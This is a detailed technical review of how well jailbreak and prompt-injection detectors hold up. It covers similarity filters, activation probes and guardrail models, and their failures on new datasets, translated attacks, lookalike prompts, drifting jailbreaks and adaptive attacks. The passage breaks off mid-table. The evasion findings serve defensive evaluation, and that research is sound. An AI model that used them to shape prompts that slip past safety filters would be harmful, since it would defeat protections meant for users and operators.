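Detectors usually do worse on attacks from a source their builders never used, and how much worse depends on the attacks. A similarity detector can miss a harmful prompt if its encoder places the prompt far from every stored attack. In the most detailed test of a pure similarity detector, the detector caught 91.9% of the attacks in one new dataset and 3.3% in another, at a false positive rate of about 1%. Detectors that learn from labelled examples also lose accuracy on new sources, although their results in ordinary tests are often near perfect.

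A distribution shift is a difference between the prompts used to build a detector and the prompts it later receives. Researchers measure its effect with a held-out-source test, which runs the detector on a dataset that contributed no training examples. The tests below are all static, meaning that researchers collect the attacks beforehand and nobody rewrites an attack after the detector catches it. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch attacks from someone who adapts, though a poor result shows that it fails even without such an attacker.

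### A similarity detector on four datasets

Alanova and colleagues took all the references for their multilingual filter from one public English dataset, prompt-injection-safety. They started with 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept only the prompts that at least one of two guard models also classified as unsafe. This left the 13,811 stored attacks, which the filter embeds with the encoder BGE-M3.

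They tested it on other prompts from the same dataset and on three new ones. Safe-Guard consists mostly of prompt injections that follow familiar templates. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on varied subjects, and Aegis 2.0, from the chip company Nvidia, covers many kinds of unsafe content. The results for English prompts were:

| Test set | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Threshold needed | Recall at 0.66 | False positive rate at 0.66 |
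|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the references | 0.83 | 25.6% | 0.79 | 98% | 80% |
| Safe-Guard | 0.99 | 91.9% | 0.68 | 94% | 2% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.62 or 0.72 | 23.0% | 0.81 | 80% | 55% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 3.3% | 0.81 | 29% | 12% |

The last two columns come from a test of reference-set size. Its threshold is not reported, but the English figures fit a value of about 0.66. Alanova and colleagues report one JailbreakBench AUC in their main results and the other in their comparison of encoders, and do not explain why they differ. The 23% recall on JailbreakBench is imprecise because it was measured on only 100 harmful prompts. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 32%.

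The filter did far better on Safe-Guard than on new prompts from its own source, so an unfamiliar source is not always harder. Recall at a strict false positive rate depends on the scores of harmless prompts as well as those of attacks. In the dataset that supplied the filter's stored attacks, four in five harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.66 or more with at least one of those attacks.

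Even the strict recall figures are optimistic, because each one uses a threshold suited to its own test set, while an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) lists tuning the threshold separately for each dataset as a common weakness of published evaluations, and uses a single threshold for all 16 of its benchmarks. Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold, 0.66, intended to keep false positives near 1%. On the English test sets, it comes close to that rate only on Safe-Guard.

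Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks like those in Aegis. At 3.3% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the filter catches 33 attacks, misses 967 and raises 9,990 false alarms, so about one flag in 300 is correct. If the attacks resembled Safe-Guard's instead, the filter would catch 919, but still only one flag in 12 would be correct. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests detectors that screen what an AI agent's tools return, reports recall at 1% false positives for the same reason.

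### Translation and choice of encoder

Alanova and colleagues translated the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model. Translation can make attacks much more effective. They sent 500 attacks from the same dataset as the references to the small model Qwen3-4B, and 14 succeeded in English, compared with 214 in M2M100's Russian translation.

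Translating the prompts reduced the filter's recall less than changing the dataset did. On Safe-Guard, strict recall fell from 91.9% in English to between 78.5% and 87.7% in translation. On Aegis, it stayed in single digits in every language and was slightly higher for translated prompts than for English ones. Matching prompts to English references across languages therefore works reasonably well for attacks that resemble the references. However, the translations were automatic and were not selected to lower the similarity score.

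Changing the encoder did not solve the problem with varied attacks. The highest strict recall on Aegis was 7.3% across three encoders and all the translations. The encoders differed more on some translated prompts. On M2M100's Chinese translations of prompts from the references' own dataset, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of the attacks at 1% false positives and multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8%, although their AUCs were closer, at 0.78 and 0.73 respectively.

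### How the filter cut successful jailbreaks by 96%

Alanova and colleagues also put the filter in front of three language models and counted how many attacks still succeeded. On average, the filter reduced successful attacks by 96.2% on the dataset the references came from, 50.0% on Safe-Guard, 43.7% on JailbreakBench and 18.6% on Aegis. The 96.2% reduction is hard to reconcile with a strict recall of 25.6% on the same dataset.

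They do not state the threshold behind the 96.2%, but their counts show that it was loose enough to block nearly all attacks. They give the number of attacks that succeeded despite the filter and the success rate among those that passed it, so dividing the first by the second gives the number that passed. For the Russian prompts from M2M100 on Qwen3-4B, five attacks succeeded at a rate of 62.5%, so only eight of the 500 passed. In the other translated cases with at least one success, between 4 and 14 passed, so the filter blocked 97% to 99% of attacks in all these cases.

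At the strict threshold, about three quarters of the attacks would have passed. Even at a looser threshold of about 0.66, the filter caught only 70% to 91% of translated attacks from this dataset and flagged 29% to 55% of the harmless prompts. The jailbreak test therefore probably used an even lower threshold, which would have produced more false positives. That test counted only attacks, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 100%.

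The smaller reduction on Aegis also came with a substantial number of false positives. From the counts, the filter appears to have blocked about 31% of the English attacks. This is close to its recall at a threshold of 0.66, where it also flagged 12% of harmless prompts.

### More references, or different ones

A larger reference set helps most on attacks that the filter already handles well. On English prompts, increasing the set from a quarter of its size to the full 13,811 had these effects:

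| Test set | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 82% to 94% | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62% to 80% | 28% to 55% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 17% to 29% | 5.5% to 11.8% |

The extra references added few false positives on Safe-Guard, but on JailbreakBench they added more false positives than correct detections. Lowering the threshold also raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Alanova and colleagues did not compare the smaller and larger reference sets at the same false positive rate, so it is unclear whether adding references improved detection more than lowering the threshold would have.

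*Beyond AUROC* gives cleaner evidence on what happens when a builder adds examples of an attack that the detector misses. The researchers used the detector that compares a model's hidden states with stored prompts and then looks for outliers. They replaced 200 of its 800 stored harmful prompts with examples built like the missed attack, and reset the threshold each time to allow 5% false positives.

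| Protected model | Recall on the missed attack | Average recall on 11 other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.2% to 100% | 78.5% to 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% to 100% | 56.3% to 49.2% |
| Llama 2 | 4.0% to 70.6% | 61.0% to 56.4% |
| Mistral | 43.8% to 32.4% | 47.2% to 9.5% |

The change largely fixed the problem it targeted on three of the models, but made other results moderately worse. On Mistral, it made everything worse. With a nearest-reference rule, recall on other attacks would fall only if the operator raised the threshold to keep false positives steady.

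### Why ordinary tests look so good

Most studies of trained detectors pool several datasets and test on a randomly held-out share of the prompts, so the training data may contain near-copies of test prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) measured the effect on a fine-tuned language model. With a random split, accuracy was 100.0%, and 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When the researchers withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

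The largest held-out-source test covers activation probes. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The full set includes direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and questions. Fomin fitted a logistic regression to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using the hidden state of the model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of each user message.

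Fomin then evaluated the probe in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, one divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so prompts from every dataset appear on both sides. In the held-out-source test, Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. (Two similar datasets counted as one, which gave 17 rounds.)

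| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on held-out sources | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The chance that the Llama probe scores a random attack below a random harmless prompt rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.912.

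The average also hides large differences between datasets. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It flagged 0.4% of the harmless questions in the Dolly dataset and 17.4% of the emails from the energy company Enron. Results on one model did not carry over to another either, as the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

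Safe-Guard is also among Fomin's datasets. The probe's accuracy on it was 97.9% when other Safe-Guard prompts were in the training data and 96.7% when none were, the smallest drop among the six datasets with official test sets. Safe-Guard appears to be an easy dataset, since two very different detectors did well on it without examples from it. The similarity filter's 91.9% recall there is therefore a poor guide to its recall on other new sources.

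### Dataset shortcuts

One explanation for the gap is that probes learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises the format of an Enron email can label every Enron prompt correctly without detecting harm. The email format is then a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not on prompts from elsewhere.

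Prompts from different datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw hidden states instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

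To find individual shortcuts, Fomin checked how much the probe relied on each feature when a dataset was missing. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a weight of 2 falls to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, the retention is at most 0.2. Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is a judgement call. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts instead of 14, and a cut-off of 0.7 would give 28.

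Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. The researchers used a language model to replace the harmful content of attack prompts with something harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original attacks flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. The researchers then reworded some of the harmless versions to remove phrasing typical of the attack datasets, and the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of the reworded prompts, which shows that the phrasing rather than the content had triggered most of the flags.

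Wang and colleagues' probes also did much worse than Fomin's on new sources. Their accuracy was above 98% on the kinds of data they were trained on, but they caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench, and one caught none of it. Each was trained on a single attack dataset and a single harmless one, which makes the shortcut about as easy to learn as it can be. Fomin's probes were trained on 16 sources at a time, so more varied training data probably helps, although probes trained this way still do worse on new sources than on familiar ones.

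A similarity detector can respond to a dataset's style even though it has no training step in which to learn a shortcut. Fomin found that the embeddings of texts from the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.635, compared with 0.545 for texts from different datasets. Stored attacks therefore tend to lie closer to other texts from their own source, including harmless prompts. This may be why Alanova and colleagues' filter had so many false positives on the dataset that supplied its references.

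### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources. The table gives the change in accuracy on held-out datasets, in percentage points. Fomin tested the last method on Gemma and the others on Llama.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training the probe to hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
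| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second remedy, deleting the directions that identify a dataset, failed. Deleting 16 random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry information about harm. The remedy's effect varied greatly between datasets, raising accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, and lowering it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

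This overlap makes sense because a command hidden in a tool's output is both typical of InjecAgent and what an injection detector should notice. If the information that identifies InjecAgent lies along the same direction as the information that identifies an attack, no method can remove the first and keep the second. Fomin did not search every setting of these methods, so better tuning might improve the results.

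### Comparing stored averages with trained probes

The results of Alanova and colleagues cannot be compared directly with Fomin's, because Alanova and colleagues used a text encoder and references from one dataset, while Fomin used a language model's hidden states and labelled examples from many. However, Fomin also tested a method close to a class-average similarity detector on the same hidden states as the probe. It stores the average of the malicious prompts and the average of the harmless ones, then checks which is nearer to a new prompt. It measures nearness by Mahalanobis distance rather than cosine, which gives less weight to differences along directions in which the data vary widely.

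On held-out sources, the stored-average method had a mean accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. The two had similar accuracy on direct attacks, and the stored-average method did slightly better on some of them. The probe was much more accurate on injections hidden in documents and emails. On LLMail, for example, its accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 34.0% for the stored-average method.

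Part of that difference comes from the thresholds. Fomin's figures imply that the averages flagged about 3% of the prompts in the purely harmless datasets, while the probe flagged 6.8%. But when the probe's threshold was raised so that it flagged only 3.0% of those prompts, it still caught 60.4% of hidden injections, about twice as many as the averages. Labelled examples seem to be most useful when the attack is a small part of a longer text, where comparing the text with whole-prompt averages works poorly.

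*Beyond AUROC* reports results for two detectors that do use cosines, HiddenDetect and GradSafe, and for a logistic-regression probe, on 12 families of published attacks. At 1% false positives, HiddenDetect caught an average of 0.8% to 26.8% of the attacks, depending on the language model. GradSafe caught 18% to 22%, and the probe caught 19% to 42%. The researchers trained the probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts that included none of the test attacks. They had to adapt both cosine detectors to some of the models, so these figures do not rank the methods reliably.

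They also found that harmless prompts from a new source can raise the false positive rate. They set each detector's threshold to allow 5% false positives on Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions, then applied it to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. GradSafe's false positive rate rose to between 7.8% and 30.4%. HiddenDetect transferred better, with rates between 2.6% and 9.8%, but at these thresholds it detected under 14% of attacks on two of the four models.

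### Guardrail models on the same attacks

Fomin also ran three guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts for a chatbot. Two were PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, open models from Meta. The third was an ordinary Llama model instructed to judge whether each prompt was safe. For a fair comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match each guardrail's false positive rate.

| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden injections caught |
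|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

No detector was best at everything. LlamaGuard caught almost all the plainly harmful requests, which Meta trained it to catch, but missed most jailbreaks and injections. The probe's recall varied less between types of attack at a false-positive rate of 3% or 4%, but it lost much of that recall at 0.4%. The comparison may favour the guardrails, because Fomin could keep a test dataset out of the probe's training data but couldn't control what the guardrails were trained on.

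Two dedicated injection detectors failed in opposite ways. The one from the security company ProtectAI flagged just 4.2% of harmless prompts and caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, but it caught only 8.0% of hidden injections and none of the harmful requests. The one from the software company Deepset caught nearly all the attacks and harmful requests, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### Words, embeddings and fine-tuned models

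In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of evidence in one experiment. They trained every detector on the same 694 prompts from three datasets and tested it on three collections from other sources. The first combines harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions. The second combines injections with benign prompts that resemble them and use words such as "ignore". The third, Qualifire, is a larger set of injections and benign prompts.

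The simplest detector counts words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rare ones. A trained embedding classifier applies logistic regression to vectors from a small BGE encoder. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are language models that the researchers fine-tuned as classifiers. The hybrid combines RoBERTa's output with hand-written rules that look for attempts to override earlier instructions or to pose as the system's operator. Recall at 1% false positives, averaged over three training splits, was:

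| Detector | Training sources | HarmBench mix | Injections and lookalikes | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 27.6% | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 50.8% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa | 55.1% | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| DeBERTa | 74.4% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |
| RoBERTa with rules | 56.3% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 11.8% |

Every detector did worse on all three new collections than on its training sources. The fine-tuned models held up best overall, but even they caught only about a tenth of the attacks in Qualifire. The detectors had so little training data that these figures probably understate what each method could do. Some figures are also unstable. DeBERTa's result on the lookalikes, for example, had a standard deviation of 19 points across the three splits.

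The embedding classifier is the closest of these to a similarity detector. Its main weakness was handling the lookalikes, which reduced its recall to 1.4%, compared with 23.2% for word counts. The embeddings seem to have placed harmless prompts about ignoring or overriding something too close to real injections for a strict threshold to separate them. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the strength of word counts to wording that is highly typical of the injections in that collection, so this advantage may not carry over to other attacks.

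Fine-tuning on injections does not reliably prevent this error. LLM Guard, an open-source security toolkit, uses the same ProtectAI model that Fomin tested. With 5% false positives allowed, it caught 33.3% of the attacks in Qualifire, more than any detector that Akinrele and Gowda trained, but only 0.3% of those in the collection with lookalikes.

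## Do detectors get worse as attacks change?

Detectors get worse if nobody updates them, at least on the dated jailbreaks that researchers have collected. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and found that its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels prevented almost all of that increase. However, their detector was a fine-tuned language model. With a similarity detector, the same method could fill the reference set with harmless prompts.

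Held-out-source tests can't isolate this kind of decline because they swap one dataset for another, which changes the prompts' format and subject along with the attacks.

### Ten months of dated prompts

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 templates, each with a gap for a harmful request, from 188 archived copies of the site. They simulated usage by drawing ten templates for each day. On average, half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, which a novice would find first, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might follow.

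The other 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a dataset of prompts posted on forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so the researchers relabelled it, partly with keyword searches but mostly by hand. They kept only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts. Many of the rest were role-play stories that work for a single request. The researchers filled the gaps in the templates with different harmful requests, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising requests.

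The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers checked for attacks among them by running the prompts through a model and reading the roughly 1,200 that got a toxic reply. They found 54 more jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues built their detector by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to classify prompts. Fine-tuning changes both the model's internal vectors and the rule that classifies them. A similarity detector can adapt less because its encoder stays fixed and only its references and threshold can change.

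The rise to 5.5%, measured at a false positive rate of 0.1%, is based on few prompts. A 28-day window contains 280 simulated jailbreaks and perhaps 80 from JailbreakHub, so 5.5% is about 20 missed jailbreaks. Many of the prompts drawn in a month can come from one popular template, so one or two unfamiliar templates might explain much of the rise.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

In the weekly retraining, the current detector labels all the past week's prompts. The researchers add these prompts to the training set as if every label were correct, retrain on everything collected so far, and use the new detector for the following week. Nobody labels anything by hand after the first month. For comparison, the researchers also retrain on correct labels each week, which would be far too expensive in practice.

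| Updates after the first month | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, retraining the detector on its own labels cut its misses from about 4% to 0.3%. This works because most new jailbreaks in the collection resemble older ones. Even in the last month, the detector without updates caught 94.5% of them. When the detector flags a new jailbreak, the prompt enters the training set with the right label, and retraining on its new wording lets the detector flag variants that differ a little more. But an attack so unfamiliar that the detector misses it enters the training set labeled as harmless, and retraining makes the detector more likely to miss it again.

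Weaker starting points gave worse results. This table shows recall at 1% false positives:

| Detector and starting data | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Whole model, one week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Whole model, one week, retrained monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama), one month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
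| Classifier on a frozen Llama model, one month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Piet and colleagues ran most of these variants only once, and the original detector without updates had a margin of error of 2 points, so the small drops could be chance. The gaps between own labels and correct labels are less likely to be. The last row is the most relevant to similarity detectors because its underlying vectors also stay fixed. With correct labels, this detector had the highest recall in the table, so the fixed vectors contained enough information to recognise the new jailbreaks, but its own labels were too inaccurate for it to use that information.

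### How wrong labels accumulate

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, work out how much damage wrong self-labels can do to a linear classifier. Let $\gamma$ be the margin that training tries to keep between the examples and the decision boundary, and $\rho$ the furthest that any example moves between two updates. If $\rho<\gamma$, the loss $L$, which counts errors and near-errors, satisfies

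$$L_{t+1}\le\frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}\,L_t+\alpha^*+\varepsilon_n$$

with high probability. Here $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any classifier of this type could reach on the new data, and $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as the number of examples grows. The multiplier is at least 2, and it is 4 when examples move by half the margin. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss really does double every two updates, which would take it from 0.002 to one half in 18 updates. Piet and colleagues' detector went through about twice as many updates without any such collapse, so the worst case is evidently not typical.

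In this theory, a change is gradual only if each example moves a short distance. Slowly raising the share of very different examples does not count as gradual, and self-training did not help when Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change. A completely new type of jailbreak would therefore be a sudden change for the detector, even if it spread slowly.

A detector's "harmful" labels are also less reliable when attacks are rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. About one prompt in six in the 2023 collection is a jailbreak. At 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector would flag about 3,890 jailbreaks and 20 harmless prompts, so nearly all of its "harmful" labels would be right. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about half of those labels would be wrong.

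Malware detectors that update themselves on their own labels can get worse. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes one such Android detector, DroidEvolver. Its performance suddenly collapsed when later researchers corrected flaws in its evaluation, including an unrealistic ratio of harmless apps to malware. Alam and colleagues attribute the collapse to self-poisoning, in which wrong labels reinforce the errors that produced them. *MORPH* (2024) found that self-updates lowered the F1 score of an improved version of DroidEvolver by 2.65%, and that adding some human labels reduces self-poisoning.

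### Checking what a suspected jailbreak does

Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, looks for attacks that the retrained detector would mislabel. It tests whether a suspected jailbreak works, without comparing its wording with earlier attacks:

1. A moderation service checks the model's reply to each prompt, and only prompts that drew a harmful reply go further.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which it did correctly in 95% of trials.
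3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same surrounding text and sends each version to a small model, Mistral-7B. It counts the prompt as a jailbreak if the replies cover at least five different kinds of harm.

The third step removes prompts that drew a harmful reply for some other reason. If a long story produces the same violent scene whatever request the system inserts, the replies cover only one kind of harm.

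At 1% false positives, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply, and 18.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector missed only 0.2% of attempts at the same rate. But active monitoring did much better on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods of generating jailbreaks that do not appear in the collection. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply, the detection rates were:

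| Attack type | Active monitoring | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

Active monitoring can start only after a harmful reply, so on its own it cannot block the first use of an attack. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data. They consider its false positive rate too high for fully automatic retraining.

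### Newer evidence from live traffic

The 2023 collection contains only handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that each work with many requests. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know about the detector. Multi-turn attacks, attacks written for one request, and attacks from adversaries who adapt could change faster than these jailbreaks.

More recent data come from the security company Sangfor, whose guardrail, a fine-tuned language model with 1.7 billion parameters, screens customers' live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 new kinds of threat required updates to the guardrail between April and June 2026. The table shows the guardrail's F1 scores on six of these threats, in the order the company dealt with them. Each update retrained the model on all the threats so far.

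| New threat | March 2026 version | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

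Updating the detector for earlier threats helped only slightly with later ones, so in these cases it could not simply follow a gradual change. The figures overstate the average decline, because the company chose threats that its detector was already handling badly. Some of these threats are also subjects that the detector's training had never covered, rather than new attack methods. The detector both missed harmful prompts and flagged harmless ones. On role-play, the March version flagged 97% of harmful prompts but also 67% of harmless ones.

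Sangfor's update system generates training examples and retrains the guardrail automatically, which takes 16 to 24 hours per threat. It closed 14 of the 15 gaps and failed on an attack in a language with little training data. People still confirm each new threat, which takes about two hours. The company keeps this step partly because it makes the process hard for attackers to poison.

The same system uses cosine similarity to find subjects that the guardrail's training data covers poorly. It embeds each conversation and measures the average cosine distance to the ten closest training examples. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training examples themselves, the system keeps the conversation, and it sends groups of at least 30 similar ones to human reviewers. The system therefore treats low similarity as a reason to look closer, whereas an ordinary similarity detector would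 let the prompt through.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that updates itself when it detects unfamiliar prompts. It usually needed only two updates to reach its best result on a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation, neither triggered an update, because the prompts looked like ordinary text.

### Noticing the decline without labels

An operator who doesn't know which prompts are harmful can't calculate recall, so a detector can get worse without anyone noticing. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitors the distribution of a classifier's scores instead. The monitor detected 87% of artificial shifts, after about 40 prompts on average. These shifts were abrupt changes from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitor would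 detect a slow decline. On varied production traffic, false alarms became about five times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

A test on malware suggests tracking false positives and detection of new attack types, as well as AUC. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a classifier on three months of data and tested it on each later month. Its AUC never fell below 0.998, but a threshold meant to give 0.1% false positives gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from new families also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the classifier caught 70% to 96% of these new families, compared with 97% to 99% of known ones.

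*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether attacks have become unfamiliar. Its method compares the hidden states of the last ten attack prompts with those from each known type of attack, and raises an alarm only if no known type explains them. It detected 46% of unseen types, and a version that uses the whole history detected 65%. An operator could use such an alarm to decide when to stop trusting self-labels, although it would miss many new attacks.

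### Adding examples to a reference set

A similarity detector that stores every prompt it flags can follow an attack that changes gradually, because each new reference covers some prompts the old ones missed. But it never stores an attack that scores below the threshold as a harmful reference, so it keeps missing that attack. If the detector also stores harmless references, it adds the missed attack to them, which makes later copies more likely to pass as harmless.

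False positives spread in the same way. Suppose a harmless question about computer security scores 0.67 and the detector stores it as an attack. Similar questions then score close to 1, and the detector stores those too. Later additions can't correct the error under the nearest-reference rule, so it remains until someone deletes the bad references or raises the threshold.

An independent check on the labels avoids much of this problem. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a prompt to its reference set when the input check misses it but a second check finds the model's reply harmful. The input check is close to a similarity detector because it searches for the three most similar stored attacks, but a language model runs the process. The system started with no stored attacks, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.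 The rate approached 100% on attacks built from fixed templates but was much lower on attacks that a language model rewrites repeatedly, since these vary more in meaning.

Detectors can learn more from each confirmed example when they also train on generated variants of it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 imitations for each of several attack strategies and used them to update different detectors. With one real example per strategy, a fine-tuned guard model cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of modified versions by 93.6%. Logistic regression on embeddings also improved, but it lost more of its effectiveness on the modified versions than the guard model did.

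## How is a safety classifier tested against adversaries?

Evaluators test a safety classifier by attacking it under fixed rules and measuring how often the attacks work. They start with known attacks and attacks from new sources, then move on to adaptive attacks, which people or software design against the particular classifier. Classifiers that resist the earlier attacks often fail against the adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

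### Deciding what counts as a failure

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), advises developers to begin by writing down what their safeguards must prevent, who might attack them and what assumptions they are making. Developers should then list the safeguards they plan to use, collect evidence that these work, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the retest plan are good enough. AISI also wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

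For an input filter, a harmful prompt that passes is only half a failure, because the model may still refuse it. The joint evasion rate is the share of attacks that both pass the detector and obtain harmful output from the model:

$$J=(1-R)\times A$$

The joint evasion rate is $(1 - R) \times A$, where $R$ is the detector's recall and $A$ is the success rate of the attacks that pass it. If a detector has 90% recall and the model complies with 40% of the attacks that get through, the joint evasion rate is 4%.

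The evaluator has to measure $A$ on the prompts that pass the filter, since they may be more or less effective than the others. In Alanova and colleagues' test with Russian translations, five of the 500 attacks passed the filter and worked, a joint evasion rate of 1.0%. Using the success rate measured without the filter would have given 0.7%, but only eight prompts passed, too few to show a real difference. In other tests, using that rate could give too high an estimate, because disguising a request to pass a filter can also make it harder for the model to follow.

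Evaluators should also report $R$ and $A$ separately, because a low joint rate may come mostly from the model's own refusals. The operator would lose that protection by switching to a weaker model.

### What the attacker knows and can spend

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing but can usually send queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attacks divide further into those that see the classifier's scores and those that see only its verdicts. Applied to a similarity detector, these levels look like this:

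| Access | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
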